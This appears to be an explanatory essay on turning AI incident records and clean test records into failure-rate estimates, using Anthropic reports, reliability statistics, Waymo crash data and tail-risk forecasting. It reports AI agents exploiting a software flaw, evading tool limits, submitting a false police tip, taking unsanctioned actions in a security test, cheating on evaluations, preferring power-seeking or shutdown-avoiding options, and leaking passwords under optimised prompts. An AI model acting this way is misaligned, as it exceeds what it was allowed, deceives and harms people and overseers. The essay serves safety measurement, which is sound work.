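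In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases of four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a token or fee that protected some data
- using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, describes how the company searched for them. From July, it reviewed records of security evaluations that should have had no internet access, then evaluations that were meant to have it. It later extended the search to milder behaviour, and by October was also checking lower-risk records, staff use of Claude and training environments.

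The report is a set of examples from a search that was still growing, so counting them would not give a rate. The number of cases would rise as Anthropic searched more records, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic also runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so ten cases could be 1% of one task's runs or a tiny fraction of all runs.

### How counts rise while the rate stays flat

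The number of incidents on record is roughly

$$C = M \times r \times d \times w,$$

where $M$ is the number of cases in which the behaviour could have occurred, $r$ is its rate, $d$ is the share of occurrences that somebody detects and $w$ is the share of those that reach the record. Suppose people run 10 million agent tasks in a year and 0.03% of them go wrong, which makes 3,000 failures. If users notice a third of these and post about 3% of the ones they notice, the record will contain 30. The next year, use doubles, users notice half of the failures and they post about 6% of those. The record now contains 180 incidents, six times as many, and the agents are exactly as reliable as before.

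Many failures can go undetected. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, because the site had marked the tip as spam. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 verifiable public incidents involving AI systems in use and found that neither monitoring nor evaluation had flagged the failure in 53% of them. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because the sample includes only failures that eventually came to light.

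Reporting can distort comparisons between companies even more than it distorts trends. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the companies by these counts would penalise the one that published more. Another 18 cases came from the evaluators' own tests, where they found more than 100 cases of cheating and kept the ones they considered most interesting.

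To turn a record of incidents into a rate, the searchers must also publish how many cases they searched, using the same definition and period as for the incidents, and what share of real incidents their search would find. They could measure that share by planting known incidents among the records. The behaviour must also have been possible in the cases searched. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six runs, or 1 in 23,500. Anthropic then discovered that this search had missed some records with internet access, found a seventh run, and widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds. The resulting rate of 1 in 69 million is lower mostly because the wider search added records in which a break-in was never likely.

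The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 come much closer to what a forecaster needs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval is 10% to 36%. This rate applies to a security exercise in which the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were switched off.

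## What a record without failures can show

Suppose the agent from the earlier example had taken no unwanted actions in its 10,000 tasks, instead of 3. Its observed failure rate would be zero, but its true rate could still be high enough to matter. An agent that fails in 0.01% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, yet it would fail about 100 times on average in a million tasks for customers.

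### The rule of three

When cases are independent and each fails with probability $r$, the chance that all $N$ of them are clean is $(1-r)^N$. A tester who wants 95% confidence can reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left, $r_U$, satisfies

$$(1-r_U)^N = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $N\ln(1-r_U) = -\ln 20$. For small rates $\ln(1-r_U)$ is almost exactly $-r_U$, and $\ln 20$ is 2.996, so

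$$r_U \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, the same as the observed rate of an agent that failed 3 times in 10,000 tasks. The developer therefore can't rule out a rate of about 300 unwanted actions per million tasks. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

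The bound is the worst rate that the record leaves plausible, and a best guess would be lower. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 10,002, or about 0.01%, and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. With no failures on record, the choice between these priors has a large effect on the forecast. Under the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, the chance that the next $M$ cases are also clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-r)^{N+M}\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)^{N}\,dr} = \frac{N+1}{N+M+1}.$$

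After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 will also have none is about 50% under a uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior. For the next million tasks, the chances are about 1% and 10%, respectively.

The $N$ in the rule counts independent cases. If the 10,000 runs came from 500 scenarios run 20 times each, and every scenario either always fails or never does, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. A developer can't tell from a clean record whether failures cluster this way, because clustering can only be measured from observed failures. Missed failures also weaken the bound. If the grader catches only one failure in five, 10,000 tasks with no flags give an upper bound of 0.15%.

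### Hours without a failure

Some systems run continuously, so engineers count hours instead of cases. Littlewood and Strigini assumed that such a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, which means that it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they gave every value of $\lambda$ the same weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the assessor's distribution for $\lambda$ has density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

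$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. The median time to the next failure equals the time already survived. An assessor who wants a median of a billion hours therefore has to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

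The figure of one billion comes from aviation, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A critical system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini thought the requirement reasonable because an aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

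Butler and Finelli reached their figure of more than a million years of testing without using a prior. They calculated that even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and they noted that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

This problem is partly reduced for language models because so many people use them at once. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day produces 3 billion cases in three days, enough to bound a failure rate at one in a billion. But this evidence is available only after release, and it supports the bound only if somebody would have noticed a failure among the 3 billion answers.

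Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about 3 inputs in $10^{12}$, or about once in 100 million hours at one input per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, testers would have to watch for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that coincident errors were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

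The same caution applies when a developer multiplies a model's failure rate by its monitor's miss rate to estimate how often failures will go undetected. The estimate is correct only if the monitor misses the model's failures at the measured rate. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the false belief that misled the model would also have misled the monitors, so both would have failed.

Fixing each failure as it appears has diminishing returns. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can gain confidence that it hasn't only by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure.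 This risk is presumably greater for a language model, because retraining can change weights that the model uses for many other tasks.

### Starting from prior knowledge

A clean record can support a much stronger forecast if the assessor already had good reason to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much prior trust this takes when a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours for the test to raise that chance to 50%.

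An assessor may also have some prior confidence that the system has no fault, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. Clean cases support this hypothesis because a faultless system passes every test. Suppose the assessor initially gives it a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. After 10,000 clean cases, the assessor's probability that the system has no fault is about 99%, and so is the probability that the next billion cases will all be clean.

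That result is far too good for 10,000 tests. It arises because the assessor put almost all of the 99% on failure rates such as 20% or 70%, which the first few dozen tests ruled out. If the assessor had instead put the whole 99% on a failure rate of one in a million, the same record would have left the probability of no fault at about 1%.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this trap by asking assessors only for the part of the prior that they can defend, and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no fault, and says nothing about how the other 10% is distributed. If all of it lies on a single rate $r$, then after $N$ clean cases the chance that the next $N$ are clean too is

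$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1u^2}{0.9 + 0.1u}, \qquad \text{where } u = (1-r)^N.$$

If $r$ is high, $u$ is close to 0, because a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed the test. If $r$ is very low, $u$ is close to 1 and the system will probably get through the next $N$ cases as well. The fraction is close to 1 in both cases, so it is lowest at a rate in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u^2 + 18u - 9 = 0$, so $u = \sqrt{90} - 9 \approx 0.487$ and the fraction is 97.4%. Spreading the 10% over several rates can't make the fraction lower.

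After 10,000 clean tasks, this assessor can therefore be at least 97.4% sure that the next 10,000 will be clean, whatever the unstated part of the prior looks like. The worst case is a failure rate of about 0.007%. For the next million tasks, the minimum is only 90.5%, up from 90% before the test. The worst case is then a failure rate of about 5 in a million, which would produce no failures in 95% of 10,000-task tests.

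The result depends almost entirely on the 90% figure, and it is hard to say what could justify that figure for a language model. Engineers can gain confidence in a conventional program because its design is simple or because it differs only slightly from a program they already trust. They can also prove that the code matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which proofs already did. A language model is neither small nor well understood, and a developer's earlier successes support only modest confidence in the next model.

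Strictly speaking, the probability that a language model has no fault is zero. At any temperature above zero, the sampling formula gives every token some chance, so every possible answer can occur unless other software cuts off unlikely tokens or blocks the output. An assessor could replace "no fault" with "a rate below one in a trillion" and the calculation would hardly change. But the assessor would still need evidence to be 90% confident of that rate, and no practical amount of testing could provide it.

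Every release decision arguably relies on some prior, even if a developer who launches a model after 10,000 clean tasks never states it. That is a good reason to write the prior down, but doing so doesn't make it easier to defend. The conservative method gives no guarantee to an assessor who can't defend any confidence in advance.

### When the chance of failure changes

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure is the same in every case or every hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that this is false for most software. One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Just before that failure, the rule of three would put the program's failure rate below 0.005%.

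Another of their programs can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula $t_0/(t_0+t)$ then gives it a 99.9% chance of surviving 29 February, when it is certain to fail.

Safety standards disagree about whether to use such statistics. IEC 61508 includes a table of the failure-free experience needed for each level of safety, calculated in the same way as the rule of three. To meet the strictest level at 95% confidence, a continuously running system needs 3 billion hours without failure. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models, on the grounds that the available methods don't give trustworthy results.

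In both of Daniels and Tudor's examples, the tester has observed an unrepresentative period of the program's operation. A large random sample of all the days the second program will run would include some leap days, and the rule of three would work as usual. A constant failure rate is also a reasonable assumption for a language model with frozen weights and no memory between conversations, because it has no counter to overflow. The assumption is less safe for an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next, and a hidden trigger such as the date could make it false for any model.

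Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software restarts the count, unless somebody can show that the old data still apply.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars now have a very long record, which is easy to count in miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles it would take to show that these cars are no more deadly than human drivers. At the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three.

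Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

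The evidence is much stronger for more common outcomes. Based on Waymo's percentages, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 183. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3. The exact 95% interval around 3 events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain a gap of that size. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

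In three of Waymo's five cities, its cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's data list each of these as a 100% reduction, but the rule of three shows that the three records differ greatly in strength:

| City | Miles driven | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
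| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the highest plausible serious-crash rate for Waymo's cars is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, their rate could be over one and a half times the human rate and still be consistent with the record. Cars with exactly the human rate would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes over the distance driven in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, on non-freeway roads in the same areas. The human figures come largely from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo adjusts the injury figures upwards. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

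The 271.3 million miles also include driving by many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because each version alone would have too few. It uses a separate assessment of each new version, not this record, to decide whether that version is safe enough to release.

*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had begun to let its cars use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public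 safety" because its cars kept entering work zones. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway driving across the United States.

These incidents are compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes on surface streets, because the crash statistics count different events on different roads and leave out cars that enter a work zone without hitting anything. The mileage supports the claim that, on the streets where they have driven, Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than human drivers do. It doesn't show how the cars will behave around freeway construction, or whether the next software version will be as safe. The incidents after May, which earlier corrections had failed to prevent, show why engineers restart the count after a fix.

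### Certifying a fixed failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making a statistical bound a condition for releasing high-risk AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show by sampling that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than $\delta$. Levy and Perl say that no major regulatory framework, including the European Union's AI Act, specifies such a limit.

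One method estimates the chance of failure from the system's scores instead of only counting failures. For an image classifier, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of a picture and records the highest score the system gives any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to calculate the chance that a random alteration would push a wrong answer's score over a set threshold. The tester then averages this chance over many pictures and adds a margin of error.

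Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency braking system, for which they set $\delta$ at one in a billion per operating hour. On a bell curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies 6 standard deviations from the mean, but the largest of 1,000 samples typically lies only about 3.2 away. The samples can therefore confirm the curve's shape near the middle, but not at 6 standard deviations, where the estimate depends on it. If one alteration in a million caused a failure for some unrelated reason, 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, and an estimate of one in a billion would be a thousand times too low.

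Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified. They support the method by citing a test on a language model, in which the method's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is accurate enough to tell a system that is 94% reliable from one that is 90% reliable. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion, so the test doesn't show that the method can measure a rate that low.

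The margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent values between 0 and 1. With $n$ pictures and confidence $1-\alpha$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

To bring this down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ pictures. Testing them at a million pictures per second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the required number in advance, but they report neither that number nor a measured failure rate for the braking system. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. The 99% version of the rule of three would give the same bound from 4.6 billion pictures without a failure.

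The method is also poorly suited to language models. When testers add random typing errors to a prompt, the model's scores often don't follow a bell curve even after the transformation, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds in those cases. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit a bell curve, but the certificate would then cover only that narrower range.

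Their first step is valuable on its own, because a developer can't easily move a threshold that an authority has already published. A regulator could combine it with plain counting if $\delta$ is modest. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the developer would need about 46,000 clean cases, drawn at random from the intended use. A system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would still fail this test 37% of the time. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability has to get it from separate protective systems.

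## Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

When a test contains no failures, the rule of three uses only the number of cases, so it counts every pass equally. But one prompt may have had a 1 in 20 chance of producing the target behaviour and another a 1 in a trillion chance. A forecaster who can tell such prompts apart has some evidence about failures that haven't happened yet.

### How close an input came to failing

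The elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the probability that a model's sampled answer to request $x$ is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. So $p(x)$ was small but not zero for many of the requests that these models handled safely under greedy decoding.

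If the target behaviour is one particular sentence, a single run of the model gives $p(x)$ exactly, even when it is as low as $10^{-20}$. For any broader target, the tester has to sample, and 10,000 samples reveal little about a $p(x)$ of one in a million. Testers often measure only the probability of one sentence, or of one revealing word in it, which misses all the other outputs that could reveal the same information.

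### Extending the line

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst input will be in a deployment much larger than the test. They first draw the test inputs from the same distribution as the deployment inputs and measure $p(x)$ for each. They then convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. A probability of $10^{-6}$ has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37.

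Next they take the ten highest scores and estimate the *survival* $S$ at each one, meaning the share of all inputs that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They fit a straight line by least squares,

$$\ln S = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. To forecast a deployment of $n$ inputs, they follow the line down to $S = 1/n$, which gives

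$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

One input in $n$ should have an elicitation probability of at least $p_n$.

Suppose that in a test the top 1 input in 100 has $p = 10^{-6}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 has $p = 10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of one third. A straight line in $\psi$ means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$:

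| Inputs, $n$ | $-\ln p_n$ | $p_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test inputs, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast is that a million inputs will include one on which the system fails about 1 time in 15.

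The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. It would rise to 0.20 for a million inputs if the measured value at 1,000 inputs were about three times higher, at $10^{-3.5}$, and fall to 0.013 if that value were about three times lower. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small number.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many independent draws follows one of three standard curves after rescaling. On one of these, the Gumbel curve, the chance of exceeding $\psi$ is

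$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $\psi$ is large, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the curve's position and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $\psi$.

Jones and colleagues give an analogy for why elicitation scores should follow this curve rather than the others. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching through more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line continues. Schwarzer and Niekum add that approaching a Gumbel curve doesn't guarantee a straight line. The largest of many draws from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel curve, but the logarithm of the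 bell curve's survival function keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to one part of it will be wrong further out.

### Worst input, bad inputs and total risk

The same line can be used to forecast several quantities for a deployment. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ inputs, and its forecast is $p_n$. It matters most if someone will find that worst input and use it repeatedly.

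The *behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To forecast it, one follows the line until $p_n$ reaches $\tau$ and takes $1/n$ at that point. In the example, $p_n$ reaches one half when $n$ is about 2.4 billion, so about one input in 2.4 billion would fail more often than not.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each input once:

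$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

In the example this is about 12% for 100,000 inputs and 74% for a million. Among a million inputs, the worst one fails only 6.5% of the time, but the smaller chances of many other inputs add up. More than a third of the expected failures come from inputs that each fail less than about 0.2% of the time. A developer who checked only whether any single prompt reliably made the model fail would miss most of this risk.

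### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful technical information. For each of 19 topics, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts, so that they could check forecasts from a small sample against the results from a large one. To forecast the worst-query risk, they treated 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not had safety training.

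Their baseline was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
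| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal forecast of behaviour frequency got worse with more data. Most prompts in a test are ordinary, and fitting them more precisely does not help predict the extreme ones.

Although the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these large misses probably did no harm, because some of the risks were far too small to matter, and confusing $10^{-30}$ with $10^{-26}$ would not change anyone's decision. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

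Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

These results mostly concern the probability of one fixed sentence or word. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer containing a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, but these probabilities were larger and so easier to forecast. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit the key word more than half the time.

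They also tested the method on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant, for example, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. They then forecast how often the instructions would make the model prefer that option, using only tests in which the model never preferred it. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

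The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, because that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, though, going from 1,000 inputs to a billion means applying the same one-third reduction six times, and nobody has checked the last few. The forecasts could also fail if users change their prompts once they see what works.

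### Where the forecast errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum derived a formula for the error in the forecast score of the worst deployment input:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = \text{rank term} + \text{curvature term} - \text{occupancy term} + \text{remainder}.$$

The *rank term* comes from fitting a line to a few top-ranked scores. It is positive on average for almost any test a developer would choose, including one with ten fitted points and a deployment 100 times as large as the test. The method therefore tends to overestimate risk. This is probably partly because the forecast divides by the slope $a$. If chance makes the line too flat, the forecast rises by more than it would fall if the line were too steep by the same amount.

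This tendency helps explain why the fitted line was too low only 34% of the time. A forecaster who knew exactly $p_n$, the level that 1 in $n$ inputs exceed, would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of $n$ inputs exceeds that level is $1-(1-1/n)^n$.

The *curvature term* depends on how the logarithm of survival bends. If the logarithm bends downwards, as with a bell curve, very high scores are rarer than the line would give, so the forecast is too high; an upward bend makes it too low.

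The *occupancy term* is the most worrying because it always makes the forecast too low. It appears when a rare kind of input fails for its own reasons and the test contains no inputs of that kind. In one experiment, a program steers through a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. A test of 96 grids contains no trapped grid about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 grids contains at least one about 95% of the time. So in roughly four cases out of five, the line describes only grids without traps but is used to predict the result on a grid with them.

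The same thing happened with the password prompts. For one password, the line predicted a 35% chance that the worst prompt would leak it, but the actual probability was 93%. Fitting the line more carefully would not have helped, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the optimised ones.

Real failures don't seem to follow one pattern either. Schwarzer and Niekum examined a million real chatbot conversations, using measures such as the reply's length, its toxicity and the probability that the next token would be harmful. The distribution of extreme values varied greatly from one measure to another, and also with the size of the test. A correction that works for one behaviour could therefore worsen the forecast for another.

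### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Since part of the error depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried to reduce it by changing the model. They randomly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fitted the line to the test set, and measured how far its predictions were from the worst scores in the deployment set. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce that error, using a new split at every step.

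At first the models often became predictable by getting worse. In one illustration, the forecast and actual leak probabilities for the worst prompt both ended up near 98%. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt. The main remaining way to reduce the forecast error was to make the badly predicted prompts safer.

They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using passwords it hadn't seen in training. For the worst prompt, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold, or roughly eightfold in typical error, and the leak probability fell by about 40 powers of ten. Ordinary training to stop the leaks reduced them just as much, but improved the forecast less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts over 100 times as much. The result was less clear for the grid program, where training for predictability improved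 the forecast about 14-fold and ordinary training about 15-fold. Training for predictability did better once the researchers also applied a fixed correction to the forecasts.

Both experiments are small and their rare failures are artificial. A more basic difficulty is that the training pool included optimised prompts of the same kind as those in the final test, so the model had a chance to learn about them. A developer can only put a rare failure in the training pool after finding it, so the experiments don't show that the training would help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

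### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach is to change the sampling so that failures happen often, then calculate how often they would happen under the original sampling. Without such a change, the estimate for a rare enough event will almost certainly be zero, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Take one fixed prompt $x$. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives the answer $y$, and let $z(y)$ be 1 if that answer shows the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester has a second sampler, which gives the answer $y$ with probability $g(y)$ and produces the target behaviour much more often. Multiplying and dividing by $g(y)$ changes nothing, so

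$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,z(y) = \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}\,z(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}\,z(y)\right].$$

*Importance sampling* uses this identity. The tester draws $k$ answers from the second sampler, weights each failure by $\pi(y)/g(y)$, and divides the total weight by $k$.

Suppose a model gives one particular bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the second sampler gives it half the time. Each bad answer has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. Among 100 samples there will be about 50 bad answers, with a total weight of about 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of about 0.0001, the true probability, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. To get the same precision from the original model, the tester would need about a million samples.

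The identity holds only if the second sampler can produce every failure that the model can. Suppose the model can give two bad answers, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, and the second sampler gives A half the time but never gives B. The estimate converges to 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, and drawing more samples makes it look more precise without correcting the error.

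The estimate is not much better if the second sampler gives B once in a million times. It is correct on average, but a test of 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of containing no B, and the estimate is then about 0.00002. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, B appears with a weight of 80 and the estimate is 0.08, which is 800 times too high.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports an *effective sample size*, the number of weighted samples that contribute meaningfully to an estimate. A common formula for it is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each failure. When B appears, the effective sample size is about 1, so the tester can see that one answer has determined the whole result. When B doesn't appear, which is almost certain, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 500, so the tester gets no warning.

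Schwarzer and Niekum raise two objections to this kind of importance sampling. Building a good second sampler usually requires knowing where the failures are, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The method also works by causing many failures, which may be unacceptable if they do real damage, such as when an agent deletes tables from a live database.

### Searching for bad inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model's top choice for the next token a particular, very unlikely one. The inputs were random strings of a given kind, such as Python code tokens or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The models had between one and four layers, so they were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, which gave reliable true values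 for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One calculated which tokens pushed the model towards the target and sampled those tokens more often, treating each position in the string separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured strings closer to producing the target, so it could also find tokens that pushed the model towards the target in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

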